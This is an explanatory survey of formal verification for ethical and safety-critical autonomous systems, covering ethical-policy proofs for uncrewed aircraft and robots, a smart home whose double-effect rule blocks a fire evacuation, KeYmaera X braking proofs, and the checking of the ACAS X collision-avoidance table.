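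The agent uses this policy only in unforeseen circumstances. Its ordinary plans comply with the Rules of the Air, and Dennis and colleagues assume that those plans are ethical. If no ordinary plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate.

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank that either of them violates. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical. If the numbers are equal, the agent moves down to the next rank, and if the plans tie at every rank, they are equally ethical.

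In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner produces three routes.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) | 3 |
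| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. Turning left risks two violations and continuing risks only one, but the number matters only between violations of equal rank.

An error in the policy can reverse the agent's decision. The code listing in the 2013 paper gives the four ranks in the opposite order to the text, and with those ranks the rule would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned aircraft. A model checker would catch this kind of error only if the engineer wrote the specification independently of the program's own table.

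### What the proof established

Dennis and colleagues verified the agent in a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. The agent makes one, but the intruder keeps coming, and the planner offers three new plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2).
- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4).
- Make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the 500-feet rule (rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (rank 4).

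The verification environment made the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan might succeed or fail. AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. Dennis and colleagues proved one formula for each of the four concerns. The formula for hitting objects on the ground, φ₃, is:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Here □ means "always" and φ₄ is the concern about hitting an aircraft. If the chosen plan violates φ₃, then every plan the agent has not yet tried violates φ₃ or the more serious φ₄. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

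If all four formulas hold, the agent risks a violation only if every untried plan risks one at least as serious. This is slightly weaker than the ranking rule. After the left turn fails, two plans remain, and both risk hitting an aircraft. An agent that chose the emergency landing, with its two additional violations, would still satisfy all four formulas, although the rule ranks returning to base higher. Dennis and colleagues note that more formulas of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

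Dennis describes two other ways to vary the aircraft's circumstances. One assigns every combination of violations to unnamed plans. The other fixes the plans and their consequences but varies which plans are available. This second check showed that the aircraft lands on a road only if there is no field to land in. All these checks depend on the designers knowing every context and on the aircraft being in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, the policy might not determine which of two concerns was graver.

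### Governors that choose among a robot's actions

An ethical governor is a component that assesses the actions another program proposes. An early one, designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for military aircraft, blocked any plan that broke an ethical constraint. Blocking is not enough when doing nothing would also let someone come to harm, so later governors compare the options.

Alan Winfield and colleagues built such a governor, the consequence engine, for a small robot. They proposed that it simulate each available action and score the outcome for everyone involved, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. In their experiments, other robots stood in for people heading for a hole, and the robot with the engine could divert them by getting in their way. It always succeeded with one "person", but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both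 in 9%.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their version first selects the actions with the lowest harm score for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest harm score for the robot.

Dennis and colleagues checked a robot's decision-making in two ways. The first used a five-by-five grid containing a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. However, they proved that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in. Using PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, they calculated that one person had no chance of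 falling in and the other had a 71.9% chance. These figures differ greatly from the experimental ones, mainly because the grid was crude and let the robot reach any square in a single move.

The second check did not use the grid. The verification environment offered the engine four unnamed actions and gave each one any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There were 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 in total, and AJPF explored them all. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. This result holds in any surroundings, but the simulator that makes the predictions may be wrong. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may move into a position where every later option is bad.

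### Asimov's laws as a test case

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a governor for NAO, a small humanoid robot. They chose Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and well known, and did not defend them as a code of ethics. A second NAO played the human, in an arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. About once a second, the governor predicted where the "human" was going and simulated the tasks available to the robot. If every task left the "human" too close to danger, the governor added three more, each of which sent the robot to a point on the human's path. It then compared the tasks by these criteria, in order:

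1. How close the human comes to danger.
2. How close the robot gets to the place it has orders to reach.
3. How close the robot itself comes to danger.
4. Walking distance or waiting time, as a tie-breaker.

In the demonstrations, the robot avoided the dangerous object when it had no orders, walked to it when ordered, and intercepted the "human" even when this meant ignoring an order or approaching danger.

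Bremner and colleagues wrote the governor in Python and automatically translated its decision module into a form that AJPF can run. The module compares distances, which have infinitely many possible values, so the verification environment supplied only the results of the comparisons. For each pair of tasks, each of the first three criteria had three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. For walking distance and waiting time, there were two possible results. The environment also varied whether the agent believed the human was close to danger.

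AJPF checked one property for each law. The property for the second law, for example, requires that any task that would leave the robot closer to its ordered destination than the chosen one must also put the human in more danger.

| Tasks compared | Assumption | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not known | No result after a week |
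| 3 | Comparisons are transitive | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Comparisons between tasks are transitive if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Without assuming transitivity, AJPF also checked cases in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. The agent then has no best task and selects none, so AJPF quickly found a counterexample to the property that the agent eventually selects a task. Bremner and colleagues gave an informal proof that the real comparisons are transitive. They also pointed to runtime monitors that can detect when such an assumption fails.

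The sudden growth comes from the number of task pairs. Two tasks make one pair, which has 3³ = 27 possible results on the first three criteria. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 results. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the governor generates three. In their rescue demonstrations, however, it compared five tasks: walking to either object or to any of three interception points. Five tasks make ten pairs and 3³⁰ results, about 200 trillion, before excluding those that violate transitivity.

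### Proof instead of enumeration

A short proof can cover all these cases, for any number of tasks. The governor selects a task only if it is preferable to every other task. By definition, a preferable task is either better for the human, or no worse for the human and better on a later criterion. So no other task can be better for the human than the selected one. The proof only covers the definition, so someone would still have to show that the Python code implements it.

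In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (2016), Mermet and Simon proposed using theorem proving to verify ethical agents. They distinguish moral rules, which state what is good or bad in a given context, from ethical rules, which rank the moral rules when they conflict. For a self-driving car, a moral rule of caution might limit speed to 30 km/h on ice, while one of respect for other drivers might require at least 80 km/h on a motorway. The car cannot obey both on an icy motorway, so an ethical rule puts caution first.

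Nobody can prove that the car always obeys both rules, because it cannot. Mermet and Simon therefore turn the ranked rules into invariants that an agent can always maintain:

- If the higher rule applies, the agent obeys it.
- If the higher rule does not apply and the lower one does, the agent obeys the lower one.
- If both apply and some choice satisfies both, the agent makes such a choice.

For the car, the first invariant becomes "ice → speed ≤ 30" and the second "(¬ice ∧ motorway) → speed ≥ 80". The third adds nothing here, because no speed satisfies both rules. It matters in another example, where an agent has to tell a colleague why it cannot attend a meeting. The agent must avoid hurting the colleague and, with lower priority, tell the truth. If the true reason is an affair with the colleague's wife, the agent has to give a harmless false one. If the agent is ill, the third invariant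 requires it to say so.

In Mermet and Simon's framework, GDT4MAS, a developer describes an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and sub-goals. The framework then generates proof obligations, which are small, separate statements in first-order logic that together imply that the agent maintains its invariants. Any suitable theorem prover can attempt to prove them. For the ethical examples, Mermet and Simon derive the invariants but do not report running a prover on an agent, so there are no running times to compare with AJPF's.

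In *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017) extended the method to rank moral values, such as prudence and honesty, instead of individual rules. They acknowledge that the general formulas become very large with more than two rules, but expect them to simplify greatly in particular cases. The method restricts each variable separately, so it does not yet cover rules that link two variables, such as a speed limit that falls as the car turns more sharply.

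Proof scales better than enumeration when there are very many or infinitely many inputs and there is a general reason why the property holds. Splitting the proof into separate obligations also avoids examining every combined state of several agents. Enumeration suits an agent whose decisions depend on a few yes-or-no beliefs, especially if nobody knows in advance why the property should hold. It also returns a counterexample when the property fails.

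### Recent work

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies agent verification to a safety rule for a four-wheeled inspection robot intended for nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software uses unverified probabilistic methods, and a separate agent with a single plan oversees it. If the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped. An override component then replaces all movement commands with zero speed.

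The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. AJPF cannot express time limits, so Benjumea and colleagues verified the weaker property that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent adds the belief that it has stopped itself, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. Their published listing of the verification environment also generates only the belief "stopped". Unless other code supplies "too close", the property is trivially true because the agent never believes it is too close.

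Benjumea and colleagues also modelled the override component in the program verifier Dafny. Dafny proved that the component outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but they describe the real component as resuming once stop requests cease. The evidence that the robot itself stops comes from laboratory tests, in which they moved obstacles into its way and it stopped every time. They caution that a robot that stops beside a hazard may still be unsafe, and they claim no guarantee for the system as a whole.

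Ghosh and Smith (2026) returned to ethical rules for uncrewed aircraft. According to Drechsler and Plump, Ghosh and Smith build abstract models in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, the categories of deontic logic. They then use model checking, an exhaustive search, to analyse the agent's behaviour, including when the context changes or several agents interact, and demonstrate the method on an uncrewed aircraft. However, the three categories alone are not enough to choose an action when every available one is forbidden, a case that a ranking handles.

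Apart from its strict rules, Drechsler and Plump's C program follows almost the same rule as the 2013 aircraft agent. They demonstrate the program on examples but report no proof that it implements the rule. Such a proof would be easy to produce by checking every case. The program describes each action by six yes-or-no facts, which gives 64 kinds of action and 4,096 ordered pairs, and a computer could check them all almost instantly.

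*Formal Raising* also proposes using formal ethical properties to guide an AI model while it learns, for example by turning ties between actions into new training examples or questions for a human teacher. Drechsler and Plump have not trained a model this way.

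## How can a verified ethical system still do the wrong thing?

The proofs about aircraft and robots established that a program follows its ethical policy, but did not establish that the policy leads to good decisions. In a case from Dennis and Fisher's own research, the designers gave a smart home a well-known moral principle, and the home would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night because it would have had to switch on the lights.

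### The smart home that would not evacuate

The home followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine allows a harm that is a side effect of doing good, but not a harm that someone intends or uses as a means. On this view, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, knowing it may shorten the patient's life, but may not shorten the patient's life to end the pain.

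The home's software, Juno, is a version of an earlier ethical reasoner called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), rebuilt so that the model checker AJPF can analyse it. A designer supplies the available actions, the background facts, the possible consequences and a set of mechanisms, which are rules for when each consequence occurs. The simplified example has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
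- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, people being safe has a utility of +10, and everything else has a utility of 0. The designer also lists the intended consequence of each action. For turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on, and for attempting an evacuation, it is that people leave the house.

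Suppose there is a fire at night. The published mechanisms do not connect fire with danger, but Dennis includes that link in a fuller version of the example. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Doing both would get everyone out. The table applies the five conditions of double effect to doing both. In the table, u is utility, a is an action, c is a consequence and x ⇝ y means that x causes y.

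| Condition | In symbols | In the smart home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: the action itself is not bad | u(a) ≥ 0 | Both actions: 0 | Pass |
| Intention: no intended consequence is bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c | Lights on: −1 | Fail |
| Aim: some intended consequence is good | u(c) > 0 for some intended c | Lights on: −1; people leave: 0 | Fail |
| Means: nothing bad causes anything good | If x ⇝ y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0 | Lights on (−1) ⇝ people are safe (+10) | Fail |
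| Balance: the total is positive | Σ u(c) > 0 | −1 + 10 = +9 | Pass |

In this model, x causes y if both are true and y would become false if x alone changed to false. If the lights were off, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The lights are therefore a cause of safety, and the means condition forbids using them despite the total of +9. The condition depends only on whether a utility is negative, so using a little electricity counts the same as a death.

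The other three options fail the balance condition, which requires a total above 0. Turning on the lights alone scores −1, while attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing each score 0. The rule therefore permits none of the four options, and the residents stay in the house.

The means condition has an odder result during the day, when the lights make no difference to whether people can see and so count only as a side effect. The condition then allows the home to waste electricity during an evacuation, even though it forbids using electricity to make an evacuation possible.

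Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the means condition. Under their published definitions, the intention and aim conditions also fail, because "lights on" is an intended consequence and "people are safe" is not. Without "people are safe" as an intended consequence, the conditions would forbid an evacuation even in daylight.

These two faults are easy to repair. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, had already found that users struggled to specify the goals of each action, so they wrote a procedure that assigns each action whichever of the system's general goals it causes. If the home's general goal is that people are safe, both actions aim at safety. The intention and aim conditions then pass, but the means condition still fails.

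Juno's designers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. Changing "electricity used" to false would then leave the lights on and everyone safe, so electricity use would no longer count as a means to safety. This works in the model but reverses the physics, since a lamp shines because current flows through it. If a designer modelled the current as causing the light, the ban would return. In Dennis's fuller version, leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Changing how electricity use is modelled would not be enough there, because leaving is itself the means to safety.

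A home could not correct such a model itself. According to the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), people have to build HERA's causal models in advance, and the agent cannot modify them when circumstances change.

### Why approval of each line is not enough

Some proponents of explicit ethical rules argue that stakeholders can read and approve the rules and priorities, which would make the system correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Most residents would accept that lights cost a little, that safety matters far more, that people need to see to get out, and that one should not do harm as a means to good. None of these statements mentions leaving people in a fire, and only in combination do they forbid the system from turning on the lights to help people escape. The researchers who built the model missed this implication.

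Stakeholders need to see what the rules lead to, as well as understand each line. Translating the lines into plain English would not have helped much, because they were already easy to understand. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest letting users ask a robot "What would you do?" and watch its internal simulation of the situation. This would have revealed the fault at once if a resident had thought to ask about a fire at night.

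### Two kinds of property to prove

Dennis and Fisher divide the provable properties of ethical systems into two kinds. The first kind concerns whether the program correctly implements its ethical theory. This usually means proving that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory, as in the proofs about the robot that followed Asimov's laws. Such a proof can catch a programming error, like a ranking in reverse order. It would not catch the smart home's fault, because Juno applied double effect exactly as its conditions require.

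The other kind concerns whether the program makes the correct choice in a named scenario. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it always chooses to evacuate if there is a fire, regardless of the time of day or other background facts. Checking one such scenario can replace a great many tests. In the example above, a model checker would return the counterexample "fire, no daylight".

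Scenario checks cannot catch a failure in a situation that nobody named or that the model cannot express. The example leaves out smoke, locked doors and residents who cannot walk. A home that evacuated everyone every night would also pass the fire check, so the designer needs another scenario in which the home should leave people in bed.

Dennis also lists "sanity checking" properties, such as legal constraints and overriding safety concerns, which should hold whichever theory the designer has chosen. These are useful when the values can change after installation. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them.

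### Double effect in a theorem prover

A theorem prover would not have prevented the fault either. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in their deontic cognitive event calculus and tested it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing that person in front of it. The doctrine allows the agent to switch the trolley but not to push the person.

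Their conditions are similar to Juno's, but the ethical code must also not forbid the action, and the net benefit must exceed a threshold. In the tests, each death had a utility of −1 and the threshold was 0.5. To decide whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the method removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still happens.

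If the person on the side track were not there, the switched trolley would still miss the other two people, so that person's death is a side effect. If the person the agent would push were not there, nothing would stop the trolley, so that death is a means. The prover, ShadowProver, took 0.49 seconds to settle this condition for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. Each scenario had fewer than 40 formulas.

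In the smart home, removing the lights leaves everyone in the dark, so this test also classifies the lights as a means to safety. As long as "lights on" has a negative utility, the prover would forbid the evacuation too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the test also becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. For example, a sore arm after a vaccination would count as a means to immunity, because removing the patient removes both.

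Checking compliance with their version of the doctrine requires a verifier to know a lot about an agent's intentions. They imagine two driverless cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. The action and the utilities are the same, but only the car that hasn't learned this complies with the doctrine. Nobody can verify compliance from a system's inputs and outputs alone, and asking the system what it intends relies on its honesty. In the trolley tests, the researchers supplied an obligation as an axiom, and the prover used it to derive the intention to save the two people.

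Two of the conditions also depend on the absence of a proof. An action passes them if the prover can derive neither that it is forbidden nor that the agent intends the harm. If the designer forgot to include a prohibition, the action therefore counts as permitted. Even a sound prover may miss a prohibition if it runs out of time. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) later sketched an algorithm to help automate proofs in this logic.

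### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

Checking a system against scenarios requires a correct answer for each one, but many dilemmas have no answer that everyone accepts. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes to a trolley problem change people's judgements, and that populations disagree about many of the answers. The doctrine of double effect does not always match common opinion. In one variant, most philosophers accept switching the trolley even though the harm serves as a means. Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to allow such cases if the agent does not intend the harm.

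The choice of ethical theory can decide the outcome. HERA can also apply Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. In HERA's version, an action may use people as a means only if its goal also benefits them. In one of Juno's night-time settings, being awake has a utility of −1 and affects residents badly. If the home must wake them to rescue them from a fire, the Kantian rule permits it because the same residents benefit, but double effect forbids it because waking them is a bad means to a good end.

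Charisi and colleagues point out that anyone who chooses ethical principles for a machine is settling long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc. They also warn of cultural imperialism, because a product may carry its makers' ethics into a society that does not share them. A sceptic could conclude that a proof of ethical behaviour shows only that the system follows somebody's opinion about ethics.

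One reply is that people can at least dispute priorities that are explicit. Charisi and colleagues cite a policy planned by Germany's transport ministry under which driverless cars would put avoiding injury before avoiding property damage and would not classify people by age or size. Anyone can read such a policy and object before the cars are on the road. But as the smart home example shows, people can read a rule without foreseeing its consequences.

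Another reply is that a system can report a tie instead of hiding it, as Drechsler and Plump's program does when its priorities cannot separate two actions. Juno could similarly report that double effect permits none of the home's options. But the fire would keep burning, so someone has to choose a default action in advance, and that choice is also an ethical decision.

The most convincing reply is to prove only what people agree on. Fisher and colleagues describe a possible division of behaviour into clearly ethical, clearly unethical, and lacking a clear consensus. A specification could cover the clear cases and leave the rest to legislators, owners or a human on call. The smart home's failure was a clear case, as nobody thinks that people should stay in a burning house to save electricity. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the cases people disagree about, and they may also disagree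 about which cases those are. For example, many people would let a driver speed to save a life, but Fisher and colleagues report that German law did not allow it when they wrote.

### What certification would require

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. It is a legal judgement rather than a scientific one, though it can draw on proofs. They divide an autonomous system into three layers:

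- **Reactions:** fast, low-level control, such as an autopilot.
- **Rules:** the regulations for normal operation, such as the Rules of the Air.
- **Principles:** priorities for situations that the rules do not cover, or in which it may be right to break them.

Under one proposal, regulators would state which regulations each system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect and which outcomes would be bad, including those that seem too obvious to mention to a human operator. They would also state how busy the system will be. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, so its specification needs a limit on how long flights wait for clearance.

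Fisher and colleagues propose looking for the unwritten requirements by starting from how authorities license people for the same job. A written exam can show that a pilot understands the rules, but software could pass it by memorising them, so the software has to apply the rules in realistic situations. Engineers should also list what examiners take for granted, such as that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and does not want to crash. Turning on the lights so that people can escape is a similar requirement, because no one would think to test a human caretaker on it.

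The specification also has to state when breaking a rule is right. A drone that is about to crash should warn air traffic control and enter a forbidden zone over empty land rather than obey the boundary and come down on a populated area.

Several groups have a claim to approve such a specification. Charisi and colleagues name designers, users, and regulators and insurers, and each group needs different evidence. Farrell and colleagues add legal experts and people who never use the system but are affected by it. They also want machine learning specialists involved early, so that nobody writes requirements the components cannot meet. The requirements should cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms as well as safety.

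It is less clear who has the final say. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that authorities treated domestic robots variously as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electrical equipment. Software assistants, including those that control smart-home devices, faced only general consumer rules and the rules for the services they used. Charisi and colleagues note that BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics, identifies ethical issues that designers should consider but does not prescribe the answers. Most standards are also written in ordinary language, and Fisher and colleagues judged it not yet possible to turn them into formal specifications that a tool could check.

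Farrell and colleagues report in 2026 that existing standards do not suit systems that adapt after deployment, which need continuing checks rather than a single approval. They expect shared terminology and templates for evidence within ten years, and reusable patterns for safety arguments in ten to twenty. They put broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away.

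## How are machines that move proved safe?

A car that always decides to brake for an obstacle can still hit it if it decides too late. Proofs about an agent's decisions cannot rule this out, because stopping in time depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the time between decisions. Model checkers handle continuous quantities poorly, as Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's crude grid model of a rescue robot showed.

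Engineers call a machine that moves under software control a hybrid system. The software makes decisions at separate moments, and between them the machine moves according to differential equations, which describe how fast quantities such as position and speed change. A safety proof needs both the software and the equations. For example, a car's program may contain the rule "brake when the obstacle is 11 metres away". Whether that rule is safe depends on how far the car travels before the program next runs, and calculating that distance requires the equations of motion.

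### Differential dynamic logic

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic to describe both parts in one language. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists early applications to lane control on highways, lifts and surgical robots. The logic describes a machine as a hybrid program, which combines these constructs:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
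| x := * | Set x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise abandon the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Run α any number of times, or not at all |

A safety specification usually has this form:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here "ctrl" is the control program and "plant" is the physical motion. The box [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. The formula therefore means that if the machine starts in a state satisfying "init", it is in a safe state after any number of rounds of deciding and moving. Prebet and Platzer (2026) point out in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that this also covers every moment during the motion, because a run may stop at any time.

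KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Because a loop may repeat any number of times, it relies on an invariant instead of checking the runs one by one. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) shows that the proof of a loop has three parts: the invariant holds at the start, it implies safety, and one pass through the loop preserves it. A person often has to supply the invariant. The tool's predecessor, KeYmaera, had procedures that search for one, but *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that they may fail in practice.

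Like a proof assistant, KeYmaera X has a small trusted core that checks every logical step. The problems left at the end are usually about real-number arithmetic, which is decidable but can be extremely slow to solve. KeYmaera X passes them to outside software such as Mathematica, which the user must also trust.

### When may a car accelerate?

Prebet and Platzer use the example of a car that must stop before a fixed point. The car is at position x with speed v, and the obstacle is at m. At least once every e seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate b and accelerating at rate A. The model is:

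- **Control:** a := −b ∪ (?G; a := A)
- **Motion:** t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ e ∧ v ≥ 0}
- **Safety:** x ≤ m

The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if condition G is true. The task is to find a G that keeps the car safe.

A car braking at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). A natural invariant is that the car could still stop in time if it braked now:

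x + v²/(2b) ≤ m

This condition implies safety because v²/(2b) is never negative. It must also hold at the start, since no controller can save a car that is already too close to stop. The proof must then show that each choice the controller makes preserves the condition.

While the car brakes, x grows at rate v, and v²/(2b) changes at rate 2v(−b)/(2b) = −v. The two rates cancel, so the left side of the invariant stays constant. KeYmaera X can use this kind of argument to prove a property of the motion without solving the differential equations.

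While the car accelerates, the left side grows at rate v + vA/b, or (A/b + 1)v. Over e seconds the car covers Ae²/2 + ev metres, so the left side grows by (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev). The invariant survives if there was room for this growth, which gives the condition G:

m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

Suppose v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and e = 0.1 s. The first term is 100/10 = 10 m. The second is 1.4 × (0.01 + 1) = 1.414 m. The car may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 11.414 m away.

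Following the car's motion gives the same number. It accelerates for 0.1 s, covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then brakes over 10.2²/10 = 10.404 m, for a total of 11.414 m. If the controller runs again in less than 0.1 s, the left side grows less, so the condition is still sufficient.

The proof holds for all positive values of A, b and e, so nobody has to repeat it for each car. It also covers every controller that obeys the condition, including one that always brakes and never reaches its destination.

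The car needs the extra 1.414 m because its controller senses and reacts only at intervals. If it could sense its position continuously and react instantly, 10 m would be enough. Engineers often find this idealised version easier to prove safe, but they cannot build it. Prebet and Platzer show how to transform the idealised model into the periodic one in four steps, proving at each step only that the change is harmless. For example, when a step replaces the 10 m threshold with the 11.414 m one, the prover only has to establish that the new threshold is always at least as cautious as the old one.

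### Where the braking proof stops applying

The proof relies on environment assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the obstacle's behaviour. Suppose the car's sensors measure a distance of exactly 11.414 m to the obstacle, and the car accelerates for one interval and then brakes as hard as it can. The table shows what happens when only one assumption at a time is false.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Car's speed at impact |
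|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² | The road is wet and they achieve 3 m/s² | 6.5 m/s |
| The distance reading is current | The reading is 0.2 s old, and the car has since moved 2 m | 4.5 m/s |
| The obstacle stands still | The obstacle approaches at 1 m/s | 3.7 m/s |

In the second case, the obstacle is actually 9.414 m away when the controller decides. The car needs 10 m to stop even if it brakes immediately, so it is already outside the invariant.

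A designer can weaken each assumption by requiring more distance to the obstacle. With b set to 3 m/s² from the start, the condition requires 18.35 m and the car is safe on the wet road, but it keeps the same distance on dry roads, where it could stop much sooner. The designer can likewise add the distance the car may travel during the sensor delay, or the distance a pedestrian may walk. The specification x ≤ m also allows the car to stop with its bumper touching the obstacle, so a practical version needs a margin.

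### ACAS X

The best-known application of this logic is to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

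ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores, which its designers calculated by optimising a probabilistic model of encounters. The table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, too many to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out where the other aircraft, the intruder, has to be for each kind of advice to be safe. They then compared these safe regions with the table.

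Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching that speed. The lowest compliant path therefore curves upwards at exactly that acceleration, then climbs in a straight line at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Because every other compliant path lies above this one, the intruder is safe if it is always below or to the side of the puck as the puck moves along the lowest path.

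They used KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs in the model as long as every piece of advice satisfies this condition, however often the advice changes. The condition refers to every future moment, which makes it slow to check, so they also wrote a version that needs only a few comparisons and proved the two equivalent. Further proofs cover pilots who respond late and aircraft that do not meet head-on.

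The comparison used a July 2014 version of the table and 4,461,600 head-on encounters in which the pilot had not yet received any advice. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the first advice did not satisfy the condition. (The paper gives 1.2%, which does not match its counts.) In 11,524 of these, the intruder was too close for any advice to work. In the other 32,782, different advice would have been safe.

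In one case, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 33 feet per second. If neither aircraft changes course, the pilot passes 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft rises another 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, and they pass about 32 feet apart.

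Some discrepancies result from a design choice and are not faults. The designers wanted few unnecessary alarms, so ACAS X may begin with mild advice and strengthen it later, whereas the 2015 condition requires the first advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The ACAS X team had independently found some of the problems through simulation.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved a second condition that allows for later corrections. They compared a newer version of the table with both conditions. For the second condition they used all 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores, and for the first they used only the 196 billion or so in which no earlier advice was in force. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations,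 they found:

- About 15 billion situations in which the first advice was not safe by itself but other advice would have been.
- Between 31.6 million and 898.7 million in which later advice might not be able to correct the first, although a safe sequence existed.

Even the smaller figures overstate the danger, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so advice that fails them may still be safe. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it did not cover situations between those stored in the table, where ACAS X interpolates. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, and the proof applies only to the conditions.

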